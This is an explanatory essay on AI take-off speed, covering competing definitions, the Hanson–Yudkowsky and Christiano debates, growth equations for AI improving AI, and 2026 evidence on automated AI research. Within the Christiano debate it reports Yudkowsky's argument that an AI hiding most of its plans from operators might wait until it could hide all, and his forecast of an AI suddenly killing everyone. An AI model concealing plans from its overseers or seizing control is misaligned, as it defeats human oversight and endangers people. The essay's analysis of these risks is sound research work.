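Christiano defined speed by the growth of the world economy instead. A take-off is *slow* if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and *fast* otherwise. In a slow take-off, an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growing at about 19 per cent a year, whereas world output has recently grown at 3 or 4 per cent, which doubles it about every 20 years. The test is therefore whether the economy goes through a period of extraordinary growth before growth becomes even more extreme.

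Almost all of economic history counts as slow on the general form of this test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another in the six thousand years before that, but none during the industrial revolution.

A slow take-off in this sense can still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a calculation in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only about 1 per cent as much as humans. With a little ordinary growth added, the economy doubles over those four years, so the take-off is slow. If AI's output quadrupled each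 year instead, the take-off would be fast, but few people living through either would notice the difference.

### Hard and soft

People on internet forums more often speak of *hard* and *soft* take-offs. LessWrong, where much of this discussion has taken place, describes a soft take-off as one lasting years or decades and a hard one as lasting minutes, days or months. It also describes a hard take-off as abrupt and local, so the label covers length, smoothness and lead. AISafety.info uses "hard" for a transition that is quick and sudden. Neither definition covers a take-off that is quick but gradual.

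### One take-off under every definition

Suppose one company's AI reaches human level in January and superintelligence in October. Its abilities improve smoothly, and the company's rivals are still far behind in October. The world economy grows at its usual rate until then. The company then deploys the system worldwide, and world output doubles within a year.

| Definition | What counts | Verdict on this case |
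|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Moderate, if strong superintelligence also arrives within months or years |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | Fast |
| LessWrong | Length, abruptness and lead together | Hard in length and lead, but not abrupt |
| AISafety.info | Whether the transition is quick and sudden, or gradual | Unclear, because it is both quick and gradual |
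| Continuous take-off | Whether progress follows the earlier trend | Continuous only if the curve was already this steep |
| Baumann | How quickly AI's share of the economy rises | Not soft, since the share goes from very little to about half in a year |

The take-off is probably fast when judged by whether institutions could respond. The European Union took about three years to agree its AI Act after the European Commission proposed it, four times as long as this take-off. A government with emergency powers might act within nine months, but not if the company kept its results secret until October.

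The labels disagree because the definitions measure different parts of the scenario. Suppose that weaker AI had already doubled world output over the preceding four years. The take-off would then be slow by Christiano's test, even though the nine months themselves were unchanged. If the nine months also shrank to nine hours, the take-off would be fast by Bostrom's definition and still slow by Christiano's. None of the definitions requires a particular cause. The company might have relied on AI researchers that improved their successors, or on human engineers and a very large computer.

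### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would "foom", a word that imitates the sound of something suddenly expanding. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would leap ahead within weeks or hours and become far smarter than anything else in existence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Hanson as expecting gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This is broadly fair, but Hanson expected the economy to double every few months, which is fast by any ordinary standard. The two men disagreed most about whether a single project could take over the world.

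Hanson argued from the history of tools. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to build better ones, and keep going in private until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a long head start on some of the most important tools of the century, yet by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and was breaking up. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

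Hanson also listed conditions that would let one competitor leave the others behind. A lead grows more easily when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when firms buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. Competitors were much less unequal as farming and industry spread than in earlier transitions, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

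Yudkowsky thought such comparisons left out what would be new about AI. An AI that understood its own design could make itself a better designer. In the past, with rare exceptions such as sexual reproduction and writing, whatever did the designing stayed almost unchanged while its products got better. Cats did not improve the evolutionary process that produced them, for example, and people developed science with much the same brains throughout.

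Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) concluded that such a process should either peter out or run away. He argued that people would find the pace manageable only if returns diminished in exactly the right way, which he compared to passing through a keyhole. A reader objected that if Yudkowsky could not calculate the course of a take-off, he could not rule out a slow one. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without predicting its exact path. But astronomers can work out the range of possible paths because they know the laws of motion, and nobody in 2008 had comparable knowledge of how better AI would affect AI research.

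Hanson tested the theory against history. If changes to the designer matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with inventions such as writing and science. Writing did appear around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Hanson thought farming began when people had gathered enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up if past ones had not. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's use of history, though it does not show that a machine redesigning itself would behave like earlier inventions.

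### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The later debate was more about how smooth take-off would be. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. We should therefore expect somebody to build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, and that version should already have a very large effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in an online chat, *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021).

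Yudkowsky granted that there would be earlier versions but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. He reckoned that a chimpanzee has at least 95 per cent of a human's brain machinery, yet it gets nowhere near 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had, a year earlier, a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions. In his old comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, the reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and grows if each produces 1.001. A small technical difference can also change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators might wait to act until it could hide all of them.

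Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could increase sharply when it appeared as a side effect. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they should find any large, easy gain in usefulness early. This explains why the human case might not repeat, but Yudkowsky was right that it does not show that AI progress will be smooth. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees does at least show that a modest change in design can sometimes bring a very large change in ability.

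They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as a sharp break from the trend, made by a small team with unusual resources. Christiano thought Go programs had improved quickly because the work passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory, a jump worth a few years of progress. He thought an industry already spending hundreds of billions of dollars would have no such easy gains left. Yudkowsky doubted the money would go to the work that led to powerful AI. He argued that the Wright brothers had to outdo only the few people working on similar aircraft, however much the world was spending on transport. He accepted that powerful AI might come from the approach everyone was already investing in, but would not assume this by default.

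Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries, with trillions of dollars going into research, chips and data centres before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow by around 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would stop weaker AI from transforming the economy, however clever it was. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years.

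This objection exposes a weakness in Christiano's test. Economic output can lag far behind capability if a company keeps its best systems in the laboratory, or if the law keeps them out of hospitals and building sites. The nine-month take-off above is smooth, as Christiano would expect, but still counts as fast because it did not affect the economy until it was over.

### An intelligence explosion in a slow take-off

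According to AISafety.info, Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", even though he predicts a slow take-off. The forecasts are compatible because he uses "slow" to describe the order of events in the economy, while an intelligence explosion is a process in AI research.

Christiano described how an intelligence explosion might go. At some point AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. It might double the pace again after another six months, then after three, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings together would take less than a year. But Christiano expects a long approach, in which mediocre AI researchers come before excellent ones and companies sell each generation of systems as it appears. World output could already have doubled over a four-year period by the time the intervals become very short.

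Christiano also expected the process to start gently, because AI should overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, which would only double the pace of progress. He asked why AI would contribute little when doubling its abilities took a year, and overtake people only once doubling took ten seconds. He argued that human culture likewise overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could measure such rates, and asked when exactly human intelligence had been as fast as evolution.

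Christiano allowed one important exception. He thought a hard take-off very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. The systems would have grown powerful in the meantime, and all their effect on research would come at once. A ban that eventually lapsed could therefore make a take-off more abrupt than no ban would.

### The predictions since 2021

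The two identified one clear disagreement about the near future. In his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model had worked under the same exam rules as the human contestants.

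The result favours Yudkowsky. Christiano reckoned that someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, but he added that neither had thought about the question very carefully. A surprise about when AI reaches a given level does not by itself show how quickly it will improve from there. But Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner, and that he might also raise his estimate of the chance of a hard take-off from 30 to 50 per cent.

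The same event, however, suggests that one project may not pull ahead of the rest. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that the two companies' systems both scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five of the six problems. Two rivals reached a famous goal at the same competition, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to that of a lone project leaving everyone behind. A local take-off could still follow if one company later found something that the other could not copy.

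Coding assistants have developed much as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted that poor ones would give way to slightly better ones, and that they would make programming much faster long before any catastrophe. They now help build new AI systems, and there has so far been no intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had said only that he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so the outcome supports Christiano's view but is not strong evidence against Yudkowsky's.

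Economic growth would be a better test. Christiano offered to bet, at odds of one in four, that automation would cause four consecutive years of world economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Four years at 10 per cent would increase output by only 46 per cent, too little to meet his definition of a slow take-off. Even so, Yudkowsky agreed that a single year of 10 per cent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. He could offer no comparable early sign for his own forecast, and thought that at best Christiano might declare him right six months before the end.

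## How growth behaves when AI improves AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the shape of a take-off mainly with analogies to things like chimpanzees, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Several economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to model it with equations instead. Their models relate how good AI already is to how fast it improves, and a small change in a single number can lead to a very different future.

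### One equation and several kinds of growth

Most of these models reduce to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of how good AI is, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the initial rate, and the *growth exponent*, p, determines how the rate changes as A grows. Each time A doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^p, so it stays the same if p is 0, doubles if p is 1 and quadruples if p is 2.

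The table shows four cases that start level. In each, A begins at 1 and is rising at a rate of 1 per year.

| p | Type of growth | A after half a year | A after 0.9 years | A after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 1.6 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 148 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | Infinite since year 1 |

When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. When p is below 1, A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. This is *singular growth*. If A starts at A₀, it reaches infinity at the time

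t* = 1 / [(p − 1) k A₀^(p−1)]

This gives one year when p is 2, as in the table. When p is 1.1 it gives ten years, because each doubling then takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last.

Sandberg describes economists who reject any p above 1 because it leads to an infinity, and any p below 1 because it would mean that knowledge started from zero at some date in the past. That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a model does not have to hold for all time to be useful. World population is a good example. The 1960 projection that Thorstad cited was a hyperbola fitted to two thousand years of data, and according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), it predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve described centuries of accelerating growth well, but population growth left it in the 1970s, about fifty years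 before that date.

### Where the exponent comes from

The value of p depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Economists usually represent both with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the version for AI, A is computational efficiency, or AI labour per unit of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is ½, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, A's percentage growth rate with a fixed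 team halves each time A doubles.

With a fixed team of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Full automation changes this because the researchers are now copies of the AI system they are improving. If C is the compute available to run them, then

L = CA

When efficiency doubles, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

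If C stays constant, so does δC^λ, which becomes the k of the simpler equation. The growth exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

The exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the *returns to research effort*, r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress fades when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r equals 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. Ord, however, uses r for the exponent, which other writers call p or 1 + λ − β.

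Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. The growth rate is then about 7 per cent higher, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.8 instead, the growth rate would fall by about 13 per cent with each doubling, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

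In the long run, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. If r is 1.2, doubling the workforce eventually leads to 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which enlarges the workforce by more than the original doubling. But r alone does not determine when the model reaches infinity. Li and colleagues relate r to p with the formula p − 1 = β(r − 1). If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, r and p are both 1.2. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.2 but p is only 1.02, and the model takes ten times as long to reach infinity from the same initial growth rate.

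Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalise this to any number of feedback loops. They multiply the strengths of the links within each loop and add the results. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. In Jones's equation the total is p, the sum of 1 − β for the direct effect of existing technology and λ for the effect of AI labour. Adding a link with a strength below 1 weakens a loop. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency improved AI's ability to do research by only 0.7 per cent, the AI labour loop in the example above would contribute 0.42 instead of 0.6, and the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.92.

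The most doubtful step in the derivation is L = CA, which treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies, absurdly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency gains alone produce a growing workforce that waits for humans to do the remaining tasks, while capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, however high one of them is.

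### Solomonoff's four years

Ord illustrates singular growth with a simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 calculation of a speed explosion, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

Each doubling uses up half of the time left before the end of year four, so any number of doublings would fit within four years, and speed would exceed every finite level before then. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so this is the case where p equals 2.

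The original calculation, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was less abrupt. It assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with the existing number of computer scientists, and every two years once AI had doubled that number. The infinity came after 4.6 years if people bought enough AI each year, at the starting price, to match the whole community of computer scientists. It came after 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and after 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback eventually supplied most of the growth.

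Solomonoff wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the effective research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Even this depended on the generous assumption that twice as many researchers would always halve the cost of computing in half the time, which amounts to setting β to zero. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity shows that β was well above zero in the industry Solomonoff described.

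The infinity also disappears if no doubling can take less than a certain time, such as the three months engineers might need to design, make and install a new generation of computers.

| Doubling | Speed reached | Elapsed time with no minimum | Elapsed time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
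| 4th | 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 32 times | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 9th | 512 times | 3.99 years | 5 years |
| 13th | 8,192 times | Under 4 years | 6 years |

After four years the computers are 32 times as fast, not infinitely fast. From then on their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year. After six years they are more than 8,000 times as fast, compared with only eight times if each doubling had still taken two years.

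In this example every round brings exactly one doubling. A larger workforce might also achieve more in each round, and growth would then stay faster than exponential. Li and colleagues prove that if each improvement starts helping with research only after a fixed delay, however short, A cannot become infinite in finite time. But with a delay of three months and an illustrative r of about 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, a thousandfold increase in A would become a millionfold increase 6.4 months later and a trillionfold increase 6.4 months after that.

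### Why the rounds matter

Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* generalises this point. An equation like dA/dt = kA^p treats feedback as continuous, with every tiny improvement instantly helping to produce the next. Real feedback loops take time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well enough, but a round of AI improvement can last months, because someone has to find a better method, train a new system with it and put that system to work.

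Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the amount it adds to A, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total (the *Zeno condition*).
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit (the *boundlessness condition*).

A can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, because a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, leaves A finite. If infinitely many rounds do fit and their gains add up without limit, A passes every finite level before that time is up.

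Infinitely many rounds of AI improvement can fit into a finite time only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The millionth round takes about 32 seconds, but the first million rounds take about 14 years, and the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. If the second round instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, infinitely many rounds finish in about 20 months.

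The size of each improvement matters much less. In the schedule that ends after 20 months, A would reach infinity even if every round added the same fixed amount. But if every round takes three months, no improvement is large enough to make A infinite. A system could double in the first round, then grow fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. Its average *doubling time* would halve with every round, as in Solomonoff's series, and A would be nearly 33,000 times its original size after a year. A would still be finite, though, because only four rounds would have happened.

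Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without being singular, meaning without reaching infinity at a finite date. The equation dA/dt = kA^p does not allow this, because any p above 1 leads to a singularity. A few other continuous equations do, such as dA/dt = A log A, which Kurzweil preferred because it avoids the infinity. When growth comes in rounds, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal result. Suppose an AI measure, A, grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, A would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every date, though someone who saw the first three months might conclude that it was heading for infinity.

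Hardly anyone expected a real infinity, so the result is mainly useful for showing which quantity to watch. Two companies could report the same doubling time while one made small gains every week and the other made large gains every six months. Only the second could speed up much by shortening its rounds. Automated AI research could still be unmanageable. Ord points out that making progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of human-led progress into each year.

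### Phases and ceilings

Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. Some feedback loops, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, take decades. Training a better model from scratch takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the model stays the same.

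Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through four phases. In phase 0, humans do the research and AI improves exponentially at the familiar pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth is faster than exponential. In phase 2, the rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again but at machine speed. In phase 3, AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off. Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum goes through phase 1 in its first four doublings and then stays in phase 2, because it has no ceiling.

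A ceiling changes the equation by adding a term that is negligible at first and later dominates. For exponential growth, the usual form is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is far below the ceiling K, the second term hardly matters. When A reaches half of K, the term cancels half of the growth, and when A equals K, growth stops. Besides the limits of present chips, neural networks and training data, Ord mentions limits on resources. Even a perfectly designed intelligence might be restricted for a very long time to the energy of one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. It would also still need experiments, because a mind cannot deduce facts it has no evidence for.

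The order in which these limits apply affects how a take-off would feel. A ceiling at ten times the starting speed would stop Solomonoff's computers during their fourth doubling, before the three-month minimum took effect. If the ceiling were a billion times the starting speed, they would grow 16-fold a year for more than six years. People living through phase 1 could not tell from the growth curve which case they were in, because the ceiling term would still be too small to detect.

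### What the curve measures

All these equations leave open what A stands for, and the same progress can look different on different scales, as Ord's example of Elo ratings showed. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, at equal intervals. A is growing faster than exponentially, but its logarithm rises from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is exponential. A claim that AI is improving "faster than exponentially" may therefore depend on the scale. Whether growth is singular does not depend on using A or its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does.

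One measure of AI progress can become infinite while another stays finite. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, later one in every 1,000, and finally none at all. The number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. The infinity means only that the system has become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for a singularity that disappears when the scale changes.

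Ord thinks one of the most popular measures of AI progress has this weakness. The research organisation METR publishes a *time horizon* for each AI system, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task METR tests, but it could still be poor at learning from a few examples or at original work.

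Computational efficiency doesn't measure intelligence either, since all copies of a system might be unable to do the same things, no matter how many there are. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as making training cheaper, from *broad* ones useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate the feedback loop in AI research while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace.

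### Three loops and three kinds of explosion

Generation times also depend on what AI improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the *software* loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways of running models. In the *chip technology* loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

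They measured progress in *effective compute*, which treats halving the computing a method needs as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. The table shows their rough odds that each loop, working alone and fully automated, would make progress accelerate, and their estimates of how far each could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
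|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to produce the chips in quantity | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold using energy captured on Earth |

Even a good chip design takes time to have a large effect. A factory can start making it within weeks, but if the stock of AI chips doubles about once a year, as Nvidia's sales suggested, it takes about a year to make as many new chips as already exist.

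The slowest loop is also the most likely to sustain itself. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in their design makes progress accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but new technology has usually more than made up for such shortages. Improving software doesn't require building factories, but it relies entirely on new ideas, which get harder to find.

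Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology and then chip production, with the earlier loops still running when the later ones start. They distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. A *software explosion* needs only better software. An *AI-technology explosion* needs both software and chip technology, and they give it about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating. A *full-stack explosion* needs all three loops, and they give it about a 90 per cent chance of accelerating. In both estimates, they assume that AI has already automated the work, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

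The kind of explosion also affects whether a take-off would be local. A software explosion could run on existing chips, so the company or country with the most chips and the best methods might get far ahead. A full-stack explosion would depend on mines, power stations and factories in many countries, so it would be harder for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Davidson and colleagues describe three plausible courses. In the *gradual* one, software and chip technology are not enough, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only as industry expands. In the *bumpy* one, software improves rapidly but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and hardware then limits further progress. In the *rapid* one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making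 chips, so the hardware loops start before software slows down.

These multiples would probably have smaller effects than their size suggests. In recent years, an advance like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship held, a millionfold gain would be worth two such advances, and software's whole trillionfold range would be worth four. That could still be enough for superintelligence if the starting point were an AI system as good as the best human researchers.

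### How much the models say about real speed

Davidson and colleagues consider a fast take-off in Bostrom's sense, one lasting minutes, hours or days, very unlikely because compute is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. This is a good argument against a take-off that needs several newly trained models in a row. It is weaker against one that relies on *post-training*, the further improvement of a model after its main training run, which can take much less time. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that more efficient training could shorten the runs. They say there is no direct evidence yet of how much time-consuming steps such as training runs would slow progress.

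Present delays could also shrink. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that hardware might keep up, they cite fruit flies, whose populations, and therefore number of brains, can double within days. But they acknowledge that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, can't run any program someone writes. The comparison shows that some kind of computing machinery can be copied very fast, but not that engineers could build chip factories at that speed.

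The equations also make dates look more precise than they are. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with improvements that arrive at random. Each one doubles efficiency, and the first is expected after four and a half months. Even when they assumed that r was known exactly, at about 1.39, the time to the infinity ranged from about 10 to 32 months nine times in ten, with an average of 19. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so a forecast made when a tenth of the expected time is left has the same likely percentage error as the first forecast.

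Recognising an explosion early could be difficult for the same reason. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every improvement immediately and knows the starting rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next. This observer would need to see about eight or nine doublings to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5 per cent chance of error. By then only about a tenth of the expected time would be left, or roughly two months out of 19. Acceleration would be easier to detect if progress came in many small steps, but real observers would do worse than the imagined one because they see product releases and test scores instead of the improvements themselves. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

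A measurement of r or p describes only the present. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strength of each link can change, so acceleration might end when researchers run short of compute for experiments, good data or human judgement, or begin after a long period in which progress seemed to be slowing. Ord adds that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out a singularity. He would still count an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

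## How likely a fast take-off is

A fast take-off within the next few years is now a serious possibility, but it depends on several assumptions that nobody has tested well. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the companies from inside but also have a stake in the answer. They asked whether better software alone, running on roughly the present stock of chips, could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The argument for a fast take-off by this route has six premises:

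1. AI will do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. The returns to research effort, r, will then be above 1.
3. AI companies will have enough compute for the experiments that faster research needs.
4. Tasks that AI cannot do will not hold up the rest of the work.
5. Long training runs will not hold it up either.
6. The gains will continue until they produce superintelligence.

If only the last premise is false, progress will speed up sharply and then slow down before AI reaches superintelligence.

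### AI doing the research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. AI wrote a few per cent of the code that the company's staff approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, because a short program can contain a more important idea than a long one. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision is more useful. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

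AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new model must make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

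Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in another Anthropic staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

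Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate AI would handle tasks of several months by mid-2028, long enough for many research projects. They also estimate that AI could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. A leading company employs a few thousand. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on AI using about half a million tokens to do a researcher's daily work. The estimate assumes an AI system that is as good as an expert researcher and costs no more to run than today's systems.

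A company could settle the first premise by letting AI run a whole development cycle, from choosing the experiments to approving the finished model, and checking whether the result was as good as what its human researchers would have produced.

### How much faster research has become

AI can do much of the work without making progress any faster. The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

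METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, which matters more for a take-off than the speed-up itself.

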